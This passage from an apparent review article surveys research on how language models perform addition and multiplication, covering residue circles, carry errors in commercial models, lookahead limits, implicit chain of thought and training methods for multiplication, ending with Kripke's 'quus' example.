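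This study may also help explain the missing step in the clock method. Each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depended on the starting month, weekday or hour and the other on the amount to add. Multiplying them could produce terms such as cos A × cos B. But for ordinary sums, both readings depended on both numbers in every neuron, so it is still unclear how the model combines the angles there.

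The strongest reason for caution comes from an experiment in which Feucht and colleagues tried to control the answer through the circles alone. They moved the activations to the positions for a different sum, and the answers changed as expected, but they had made the circles ten times larger than normal. They suggest that the circles alone may not be enough to override the rest of the model's computation.

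Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, give another reason to doubt that the circles are the whole mechanism. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to place the month and the amount to add more accurately on the circles in layer 18, without training it on answers. Accuracy on questions about months rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training on answers. (The starting figure is low because the questions went up to 95 months ahead.)

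They then copied only the improved circles into the original model, and accuracy rose to just 37.3%. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. Training on the circles had therefore also changed something outside them that the gain depended on.

### One neuron, two descriptions

One of the 28 neurons multiplies two readings. On questions about the time, one reading is high when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues' scheme would class this neuron as a heuristic based on residues, while Feucht and colleagues' account treats it as one part of a cluster that computes the sum mod 5. Both can be correct, because a neuron that follows a heuristic on its own can still contribute to a sum that the group computes together.

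Papers also use these labels inconsistently. *Addition in Four Movements* lists Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix as evidence for an algorithm, but lists the similar waves that Zhou, Fu and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL as evidence for heuristics.

Another way to describe such neurons is in terms of digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds. One neuron in the units circuit responds when the second number ends in 2, or equivalently, when that number is 2 mod 10.

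Adding up support from many neurons can even be the same calculation as the last step of the clock method, which adds up a cosine score from each circle. For 36 + 59, with equal weights, the scores are:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

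Each circle on its own is a heuristic. Combined with a rough estimate of the sum's size, which rules out 195, the circles identify 95 by a rule that works for every sum in the range, so in this idealised form the collection of heuristics is an algorithm.

Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to answers that start with 9 or 95, and simple waves do not describe these features well. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) argues that heuristics and exact computation can exist in the same model.

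Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this is normal in language models. They hold that an answer comes from many parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others, and that several combinations of these may be enough for a task without any one combination being essential. They propose asking whether a sound mechanism exists, whether the model uses it reliably, and whether it controls the output. The 28 neurons do well on the first two questions for small sums, but the tenfold steering leaves in doubt whether they control the output.

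### Results that would separate the readings

A residue method has to cover every case, so if the period-5 cluster is a real adder, its combined output should indicate the right remainder for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Gaps in single neurons would not matter if other neurons filled them. If the cluster is a loose collection of rules, it could support the right remainder only weakly for some combinations of remainders. Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons miss some of their own cases, but this does not settle the question because they looked at neurons one at a time.

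The two readings also predict different mistakes. In the scores above, the closest wrong answers after 195 are 85 and 105, which tie. Noise in a residue method should therefore often produce errors of exactly 10, and damage to the period-2 neurons should produce answers of the wrong parity. The experiment with the two parity neurons fits the second prediction. Errors of 10 are weaker evidence for a residue method, because combining a rough size with an exact last digit would also produce them.

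The most direct test is to change one residue and leave everything else alone. Suppose a model is about to answer 95, and a researcher moves its circles to the positions for 96 without enlarging them. The model should answer 96 if it relies on a residue method, but should stay at or near 95 if many other rules also contribute. Llama-3.1-8B needed tenfold steering, which favours the second outcome unless the researchers' circles captured only part of the model's residue code.

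### Symbols, word problems and code

A general adding procedure should work in any format, while a collection of rules could be specific to one. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this in three Llama 3 models. The researchers gave each model the same calculations as plain symbols, word problems and Python code, and identified the most important neurons for each format separately.

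The overlap between formats was highest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Llama-3-8B kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when the researchers kept these shared neurons and replaced the other late MLP neurons with averages. They left the attention heads and earlier layers untouched, so the result covers only the last part of the computation.

They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying those of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

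Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the circuit's activations. The claim of a shared circuit has good support, but the repairs are less informative than they seem. The copied neurons came from layer 16 onwards, and probes could often read the answer from layer 19, so the patch may have copied the finished answer. If so, the repairs show that the formats share a way of producing the answer, but not necessarily a way of calculating it.

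The types of neuron they found are another reason for the same caution. For addition in symbols, the program assigned shared neurons to a digit pattern in the answer 808 times, to a residue of the answer 596 times, and to a range of answers 387 times. It assigned them to the same kinds of pattern in a single input number 222, 17 and 167 times. A neuron can respond to the answer only if its own calculation or an earlier one has produced at least a rough result. Many of the neurons in the bag of heuristics may therefore help turn a sum into a token after the model has done much of the adding.

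The neurons' roles also varied somewhat between formats. For addition, 53.9% of the neurons had the same heuristic labels in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Most of the other neurons kept some of their labels.

### Sums that fit in one token

Most of these tests use numbers and answers that each fit in a single token. Adding 36 and 59 on paper requires carrying a 1 to the tens column, but a model can find the token "95" from the sum's approximate size and a set of residues, without carrying.

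Longer numbers make that harder to avoid. If each token holds three digits, then adding 600 and 500 in one pair of tokens must leave 100 and send a carry to the next pair. The residues can't determine whether to carry, because 100 and 1,100 have the same remainder for every period that divides 1,000. The model has to use the sum's rough size or a separate signal instead. Near the boundary, its estimate of the size must be very precise, since 499 + 500 produces no carry and 500 + 500 does.

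According to Dalton, most studies of arithmetic circuits in language models leave out carries, and none has found a representation that researchers can change so that the output digit and the carry both update correctly. Dalton tried distributed alignment search on the carries in Olmo-3-7B, using 64 pairs of sums. Swapping the carry produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases at an early stage of the model's post-training and in 12.5% at the end. Feucht and colleagues used the same method to swap the starting month, weekday or hour, or the amount to add, with more than 95% accuracy.

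## What do language models' mistakes on long sums reveal?

Different ways of adding go wrong in different places, so wrong answers are evidence of the method behind them. In 246 + 155 = 401, a carry starts in the units column and passes through the tens, where 4 + 5 = 9. Several faults would give a different answer:

| Fault | Answer |
|---|---|
| The column method, with the carry from the units forgotten | 391 |
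| Each carry judged from one column alone | 301 |
| One number shifted by a column | 2615 |
| The right last digit, but a slightly wrong estimate of the size | 391 or 411 |

A single mistake can fit two explanations, as 391 does here, so researchers look for patterns across thousands of mistakes.

### Errors in commercial models

Bie and colleagues, at Google, gave commercial models 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. The researchers do not say whether the models could first reason in hidden text. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and longer sums were generally harder. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

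In a close carry error, a column totals exactly 9 or 10 and the model gets the carry wrong. These errors and misalignments together made up 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Claude's mistakes were close carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini's were misalignments.

Neither pattern is likely to arise by chance. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if its first six digits matched the sum of the shifted numbers, which would happen with about 0.002% of random answers. About 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10, so if the first wrong digit were random, only about 2% of mistakes would look like close carry errors.

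The size of the shift seems to depend on how many digits each token holds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears to read one digit per token, usually misaligned the numbers by one digit. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often misaligned them by three. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits. But tokens of uneven length can't be the only cause of misalignment, because the models with one digit per token made more of these errors overall.

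### Are the errors independent?

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of close carry errors, in which each close carry has the same probability p of going wrong, independently of the others. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 2%, a 25-digit sum with 5 close carries would be right 90% of the time, and a 75-digit sum with 15 would be right 74% of the time.

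To test this prediction, researchers took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first carry error. The counts were often near the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models were less likely to make an error at the last close carry.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, reject a related idea, that every digit has the same independent chance of error at all lengths. They tested models without tools and estimated the length at which half of the sums came out right:

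| Model | Digits per number |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 |
| Grok 4 | 73 |

If the error rate per digit were constant, a model that got half of the 344-digit sums right would get 71% of the 172-digit sums right. Measured accuracy is higher than a constant error rate would predict on shorter sums, then falls more steeply as the sums get longer.

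The two results can both be true. Bie and colleagues held the number of close carries constant and excluded other types of error. The chance of a carry error could be the same throughout any one sum but higher in longer sums. Misalignments could also contribute to the steep fall.

### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models look only one column to the right when they write a digit. If that column's digits sum to 9, the carry is uncertain and the model guesses.

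This nearly suffices for two numbers but gets worse as more are added. With four three-digit numbers, the units column can send a carry of up to 3 to the tens. If the tens digits sum to 28, their total could be anything from 28 to 31, so the carry to the hundreds could be 2 or 3. The rule's expected accuracy on the first digit of the answer is:

| Numbers added | Column sums that leave the carry in doubt | Baeumel and colleagues' estimate | With random digits |
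|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 97% | 95% |
| 3 | 8, 9, 18, 19 | 93% | 90% |
| 4 | 7–9, 17–19, 27–29 | 88% | 85% |
| 10 | all that don't end in 0 | 55% | 55% |

The two estimates differ because Baeumel and colleagues treat all column sums as equally likely, although 9 is the most common sum of two random digits.

In their tests, accuracy on the first digit fell roughly in line with the prediction as they added more numbers. The fit is looser for two numbers. Gemma-2-2B got 92.2% of first digits right and Mistral-7B got 94.0%, but Gemma-2-9B got 98.8%, more than the rule allows. On sums whose tens digits add up to 9, where the rule can only guess, the first digit was right this often:

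| Model | Carry from the units, as in 246 + 155 | No carry, as in 256 + 142 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 68% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 80% |

All three models did better than guessing, so they must have had some information about the units column. On the other kinds of sum, each got at least 96% of first digits right.

Baeumel and colleagues also tested the mechanism in Gemma-2-9B. *Modular Arithmetic*, an earlier paper from the group, had identified neurons that help produce the tens digit. They took these neurons' activations from 347 + 482, where the tens column produces a carry, and put them into 347 + 231, where it doesn't. The probability of the correct first digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. The tens neurons therefore pass on a carry to the hundreds digit. The test doesn't rule out an influence from columns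 further to the right.

Llama 3 writes three digits at once, so it could add whole groups of three. Baeumel and colleagues tested this with sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds to the thousands. Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right 48% of the time, compared with 67% when the hundreds digits alone produced the carry. They see this as the same one-digit limit, but 382 + 634 is 1,016, just over 1,000, so a model that roughly estimated the group's sum could also get the carry wrong.

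### Attention heads for near and distant carries

*How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of sums that differ only in whether a carry reaches the leading digit, such as 13337 + 16663 = 30000 and 13337 + 16662 = 29999. For Mistral-7B, the two kinds of sum were almost indistinguishable when the column that decides this was more than three places from the leading digit.

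The accuracy figures show what the models do instead:

| Distance to the deciding column | Mistral-7B, carry | Mistral-7B, no carry | Gemma-7B, carry | Gemma-7B, no carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 80.2% | 80.6% | 37.3% |
| 6 | 20.3% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 31.7% |

At a distance of four, Mistral-7B tends to leave out a needed carry, and Gemma-7B tends to add an unneeded one. A high score would therefore be misleading if the test included only sums that need the carry or only sums that don't.

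Wang and colleagues used activation patching on one attention head at a time to find where the carry information travels. When the deciding column was next to the leading digit, patching a single head in Mistral-7B changed the probability of the digit with the carry by up to about 50 percentage points. When it was two columns away, the largest change was about 2 points, and different heads had the most effect.

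Ablation gave a similar result. In Gemma-7B, removing the two attention heads most important for adjacent carries cut accuracy on sums with those carries from 99.3% to 1.5%. The model usually still added the two digits correctly but left out the carry. In Mistral-7B, removing the corresponding heads for carries ten columns away had little effect, because accuracy was already only 18%.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a program that worked out every carry and adjusted the heads' attention to match. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%. The experiment shows that missing carry information causes many of the errors, but not that the model could find the carries itself, since the program supplied them. Many of the remaining errors were misalignments, which also became more common in longer sums.

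Training on long carry chains produced a better mechanism. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on random sums and sums with chains of up to ten columns, one attention head attended directly to the column where the carry started. Without this head, accuracy on carries from four columns away fell from 99.7% to 51.6%, while accuracy on carries from one or two columns away was unaffected. The head skips every column that sums to 9, as the two-layer method for finding carries requires. Accuracy still dropped sharply on chains longer than those in training.

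### Carries as a noisy quantity

A model might also estimate the carry on a continuous scale and then round it down. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, define a "carry potential" for each column:

```
potential     =  (sum of next column)/10 + (sum of the one after)/100 + ...
true carry    =  whole part of the potential
model's carry =  whole part of (potential + random noise)
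```

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1, and a little noise doesn't change it. In 147 + 231 + 221 = 599, the potential is 0.99, so very little noise can produce a false carry.

Wen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The error rate was higher near whole-number potentials than between them. The best-fitting noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05, which would make the carry wrong about 42% of the time at a potential of 0.99 but almost never at 1.51. The standard deviation grew to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern. At one digit position analyzed in Qwen3-4B's answers, 93% of wrong digits were off by one.

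Probe results also suggested that the carry was the weak part of the calculation. Wen and colleagues rebuilt Qwen3-4B's answer digits from probe readings of the column sum and the carry, and 86.7% of the digits were right. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

Their steering experiment is less convincing. They moved last-layer activations from the average for one answer digit towards the average for the next, and the answer changed as predicted. But the last layer feeds directly into the choice of digit, so this could happen whether or not the direction represents a carry. Answers close to the boundary would also change most easily under almost any account.

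One-column lookahead and noisy carries predict errors on different sums:

| Sum | Tens digits | Potential for the hundreds | One-column lookahead | Noisy carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 + 240 = 390 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0.90 | must guess | nearly always right |
| 149 + 249 = 398 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0.98 | always right | often wrong |

Bie and colleagues count both sums as close carries, because the tens column in each totals 9 once the carry from 9 + 9 is included. Splitting their close carry errors by the sum of the digits without the carry would show which account fits commercial models better.

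### New symbols, same rule

The column method doesn't depend on which symbols represent the digits, so a model that has learned it in a general form should have little trouble with renamed digits once it has translated them. It should also give the same answer when the two numbers are swapped. According to *Addition in Four Movements*, an earlier study found that models good at ordinary addition did poorly with unfamiliar symbols or gave different answers to A + B and B + A.

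De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, replaced digits with letter strings or words and gave the model a translation table. In one prompt, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =. The percentage of correct sums was:

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letter strings | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
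| Random words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Words that form a statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Words that form a longer request | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Words that form a simple question | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface associations and do not truly reason. The first row suggests a narrower conclusion, since all four models did well with meaningless symbols. They had trouble with words whose meanings competed with the task, and o1 sometimes answered the question instead of adding.

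The models could also translate the symbols into ordinary digits before adding, so the test is weak evidence about the adding itself. It used only five different sums, each repeated ten times per row. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 have identical scores in four of the five rows, which is odd for two such different models.

### A faulty algorithm or an approximation?

Mistakes on long sums could mean that a language model uses a correct column method but carries it out unreliably, or that it uses an approximation that usually gives the right answer.

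Misalignment errors fit fairly well with the view that models learn an algorithm. When a model's answer matches, for six or more digits, the sum of the two numbers with one shifted relative to the other, the model has added and carried correctly but in the wrong columns. The error is in pairing the digits, which is a separate step from adding them.

Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were mostly in columns that total 9 or 10. This fits the second reading better, because one would expect that pattern if the model estimated whether each column reaches 10. Someone who sometimes forgets to carry should do so as often when a column totals 15 as when it totals 10, and someone who sometimes miscounts a column by one would make most of their mistakes in columns that total neither 9 nor 10.

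The digits a model writes after its first mistake can also indicate how it adds. Baeumel and colleagues report that a model that wrongly starts the answer to 246 + 155 (401) with 3 tends to finish with 391 instead of 301. They explain this as the model staying close to the right answer, but omitting the carry from the units would also give 391. Their other example is harder to explain by the column method. After wrongly starting the answer to 256 + 142 (398) with 4, a model tends to write 400, which looks more like rounding, since a false carry from the units would give 408.

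For the smaller open models, the internal evidence also favours an approximation, because the carry information fades within a few columns. The commercial models may keep that information across more columns, but their errors alone can't show how they work out a carry.

A lack of errors would not settle the question either. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote adders directly into the weights of small language models. All ten correctly answered every one of 3,000 random sums of numbers with up to 30 digits. Yet each can fail when five to eight columns in a row, depending on the adder, each sum to 9.

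### Written working and calculators

When a model writes out its working, it can add from the right and no longer needs to look ahead. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes sample answers to 66 + 50 in base 7, where the correct answer is 146. The reasoning models line up the digits by place value, start from the right and carry when a column reaches 7. These answers show that a model can write out the rule, but it may still reach a correct answer by another method, as Barman and colleagues found with Qwen3-32B.

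Writing out the working also uses up tokens. In a small trial in *Don't Train It, Write It*, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 15% of 15-digit sums with written working and none of the 20-digit ones. In 19 of the 20 failures at 20 digits, it reached the limit of 1,536 tokens before giving a final answer, so these failures are weak evidence about whether it could carry.

Letting a model run code removes most of the errors but also hides how the model adds on its own. When Bie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro this ability, it usually added the numbers with a short Python program. It was the only model they tested whose accuracy did not fall substantially on long sums. Its remaining errors came from not running code or from copying the result incorrectly.

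## Why is multiplication harder to learn than addition?

Long multiplication uses the same place values as long addition, and it also carries from column to column, but there is more to do in each column. To multiply 27 by 38, a person multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, puts the results in the right columns and adds them up:

| Column | Digit products | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out | Input digits needed |
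|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 8 = 56 | 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 | 7 and 8 |
| Tens | 7 × 3 = 21, 2 × 8 = 16 | 37 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 4 | all four |
| Hundreds | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 1 | all four |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | all four |

The answer is 1026. The column sum is now the sum of the digit products that belong in a column. If we number the digits from 0 for the units, the product of digits a_i and b_j belongs in column i + j, so the rule for column k is:

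```
total      =  (sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k)  +  carry in
digit      =  total mod 10
carry out  =  total / 10, rounded down
```

When we multiply two four-digit numbers, the thousands column contains four digit products, and ten of the sixteen products affect its digit. The carries are also larger than in the addition of two numbers, where they are always 0 or 1. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?* that the carry reaches 17 in 99 × 99. It reaches 35 in 9999 × 9999. The three labels that describe every column in addition are therefore not enough for multiplication. For example, a column whose products sum to 37 produces a carry of 3 if the incoming carry is 0 to 2, and a carry of 4 if it is 3 to 12.

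Adding up the products can be harder than finding them. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network that wrote out its working for 983 × 43. It got all six products right (36000 + 2700 + 3200 + 240 + 120 + 9) but gave their sum as 43992 instead of 42269.

### Easy ends and a hard middle

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits. Both models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time, even with the smallest training set of 6,480 examples. Accuracy followed a U shape across the digit positions, dropping to about 10% on the middle digits, which is no better than guessing. The drop was larger for longer numbers.

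To explain it, Deng and colleagues define "subgroup quality", which measures how well a few input digits predict one output digit. We keep the chosen input digits, set the others to 0, multiply, and check whether the result has the right digit in that position. The quality is the share of all problems for which it does. The last column of this table gives the quality over all pairs of numbers from 00 to 99:

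| Output digit of 27 × 38 | Input digits kept | Product | Digit it gives | Right digit | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 and 8 | 7 × 8 = 56 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Tens | 7 and 3 | 7 × 30 = 210 | 1 | 2 | 19% |
| Tens | 2, 7 and 8 | 27 × 8 = 216 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Thousands | 2 and 3 | 20 × 30 = 600 | 0 | 1 | 66% |

When multiplying two two-digit numbers, the units digits of the inputs always determine the units digit of the product. The two leading digits give the thousands digit about two-thirds of the time, though not for 27 × 38. Even three of the four input digits are little help in predicting the tens digit.

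A network can do better on the leading digit than these figures suggest. If both numbers start with 7, the measure predicts a 4, because 70 × 70 = 4900. But 97 of the 100 such products are 5000 or more, so a network could learn from examples that 5 is the better guess.

Small transformers learn the digits in a similar order. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the networks learned the outermost digits of the answer first and the middle digits last.

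Errors in the middle digits can follow a pattern, however. Bolton and colleagues tested small language models on 16,991 products. In Qwen3.5-2B's answers, 92.7% of the wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with the 44% expected if wrong digits were random. A model that computed the product mod 20, but not mod 100, would make this kind of mistake. For 1026, the residue mod 20 is 6, so the units digit is 6 and the tens digit is even. The noisy-carry account of addition errors did not fit Qwen3.5-2B's mistakes on two-digit products. The parity effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma models, and Bolton and colleagues did not examine any activations.

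### Do easy ends mean that there is no algorithm?

Deng and colleagues conclude that language models do not learn the multiplication algorithm. In their view, models first learn rules that use few input digits, then add rules that use more.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion earlier, in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products. The model did well on numbers of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones, even when its training included written working. They then broke problems into steps, such as 7 × 38 = 266 in 27 × 38, and checked how often each step, along with everything leading up to it, appeared in the training data. Familiar steps were more common in problems the model got right, so they argued that the model matches patterns it has seen instead of applying a general rule.

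This evidence is only a correlation, since sub-computations with small digits or few carries could be easier for other reasons, and the researchers had no access to the model's activations. Stronger evidence is that 82.3% of the model's correct answers when multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number came with at least one error in the written working, so the model can't have relied fully on that working.

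The failures are partly out of date. In 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit products right. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that 13 recent models got between 32% and 99% of four-digit products right without writing out the steps.

The U shape shows which digits are easy to learn, but not how a model computes the middle digits once it has learned them. Deng and colleagues' account ends with a rule that uses all the input digits and is always right, which could be long multiplication. The order of learning doesn't show how the model computes them either. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained one network that failed at four-digit products and another that succeeded, and both learned the units, tens and leading digits first.

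### Removing the written steps gradually

Writing out the steps makes multiplication easier, as it does with addition. In one of Deng and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was 73% without written steps, 86% with long multiplication, and 98% with Egyptian multiplication, which uses repeated doubling and splits the task into more steps.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (a different Deng), found a way to train a model with written steps and then do without them. The model first learns to write all the working. The researchers then delete it from the training examples one token at a time, starting from the left, and continue training. For 12 × 34 = 408, with the units digit of every number first, the stages are:

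```
stage 0:   21 × 43 =  84 + 063  = 804
stage 1:   21 × 43 =   4 + 063  = 804
stage 2:   21 × 43 =     + 063  = 804
stage 3:   21 × 43 =       063  = 804
stage 4:   21 × 43 =        63  = 804
stage 5:   21 × 43 =         3  = 804
stage 6:   21 × 43 =            = 804
```

At the end, the model has to give the answer directly. With 808,000 training examples for each length, GPT-2 Small got this share of products right:

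| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Written steps, kept | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The written steps have to be removed gradually during training. On seven-digit products, the model did worse when the researchers removed 16 tokens per pass through the training data instead of 8. On 11-digit products, it still needed at least some of the written steps.

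### Inside a network that multiplies

Bai and colleagues used this method on a much smaller network, with two layers and four attention heads per layer, and 80,800 training examples. The network correctly multiplied every pair of four-digit numbers in the test. An identical network trained only on answers got about 81% of single digits right but only about 1% of complete answers. This second network learned the units, tens and leading digits first, then the hundreds digit, but never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit. A 12-layer network trained only on answers did no better.

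The two networks responded differently when one input digit changed. In the successful network, the scores for each output digit depended on the input digits that affect that digit in long multiplication. In the other network, the lower input digits had too little influence on the middle digits of the answer.

The successful network's attention patterns suggest how it brings the digits together. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number. The network keeps information about these pairs at earlier token positions, and heads in the second layer collect it when the network writes an answer digit. These are some of the pairs that it uses for the hundreds digit, where a is the first number and b is the second:

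| Position where the information is kept | Pairs of digits |
|---|---|
| Units digit of b | hundreds of a with units of b |
| Hundreds digit of b | tens of a with tens of b; units of a with hundreds of b |
| Units digit of the answer | tens of a with units of b; units of a with tens of b |

The first three pairs make up the hundreds column, and the last two make up the tens column, which affects the carry. Bai and colleagues describe the network as storing partial products. Strictly, a head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of their codes. This sum identifies the pair, but another part of the network still has to multiply the two digits.

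They also trained probes to read the running sum, a column's total including its incoming carry. For 27 × 38, the running sums are 56, 42, 10 and 1. Each one determines the digit to write and the carry to pass on. The probes were much more accurate on the successful network. Like the attention patterns, the probe results are only correlational.

### Giving the network the running sum

If the missing running sum was the problem, then teaching it should help. Bai and colleagues returned to the two-layer network and to training without written steps. They added a small linear part to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running sum at each answer digit. The loss became:

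```
loss  =  next-token loss  +  λ × average of (predicted sum − true sum)²
```

where λ sets how much the second part counts. This is an auxiliary loss, an extra training target beside the main one. With it, the network got 99% of four-digit products right. Its attention patterns were similar to those of the network that had learned from written steps, though one head also attended to all the necessary digits at once.

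A two-layer network was therefore big enough for the task, and using 12 layers did not help with ordinary training. The obstacle was the training signal, probably because training on the answer digits gives little reward for partial progress. As the table for 27 × 38 shows, using three of the four input digits gives the right tens digit only 27% of the time. The running sum gives more useful feedback, because an estimate that includes one more digit product is usually closer to the true total.

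The auxiliary loss also provides much of the solution, since the running sums are the intermediate results of long multiplication. The experiment shows that the network can learn to use these sums, but it doesn't show that the network would discover them without help.

### How much does capacity matter?

Models can also learn multiplication from ordinary training on answers. Deng, Choi and Shieber cite MathGLM-2B, a model with two billion parameters that got 95% of four-digit products right without writing out intermediate steps.

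Smaller networks can succeed with easier training examples. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, trained networks on five-digit products, with extra examples in which one number had a single non-zero digit. The percentage of correct products was:

| Layers | Usual digit order | Units digit first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 97.4 |
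| 8 | 64.9 | 99.6 |
| 12 | 79.1 | 99.9 |

The training examples mattered at least as much as the number of layers. One layer was not enough in either digit order, but a deep network that wrote the units digit first also reached only 8.7% accuracy without the extra easy examples.

Changing only the spacing between digits can greatly improve how well a network learns multiplication. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer networks on a million four-digit products, including many examples with many carries. The networks wrote the leading digit first, without written intermediate steps, and were trained without an auxiliary loss. One network trained with ordinary spacing got 1% of products right, while three trained with a space between all the digits got 78%, 80% and 89%.

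The networks with spaces also learned the easy outer digits first and the middle ones last, but their finished method still involved something like a carry. In the best network, the activations at the space before an answer digit formed a ring, and the position on the ring matched the incoming carry. Satariyan and colleagues tested this by copying the activation from a product with a carry of 5 into one with a carry of 10 and nearly always the same column sum. Copying it after the fifth layer changed the thousands digit to the predicted one in 84% of cases, though copying worked less well for some of the higher columns. Because the column sums matched, the activation may represent the column's total including the carry, rather than the carry alone. Either would be an intermediate result of long multiplication.

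Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces help because the network can prepare the next digit at a position that doesn't also have to represent a digit. But the spaces also give the network more positions to compute with, so this result doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the training signal from that of added capacity.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distance between related digits comes from writing numbers in a row, not from multiplication itself. Wei put the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, the network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. However, the grid already contained these products, and the network was given the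 correct result of every update during training, so it only had to learn how to move and add them. A transformer given the same grid learned single updates perfectly but failed on larger grids when it had to apply them repeatedly.

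## Can any test show which algorithm a network runs?

A network can get every sum in a test right and still follow a rule that fails on other sums, because infinitely many rules agree with addition on any finite set of examples. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with an invented operation called "quus". Barman and colleagues define it like this:

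```
x quus y  =  x + y   if both numbers are below 57
x quus y  =  5       otherwise
```

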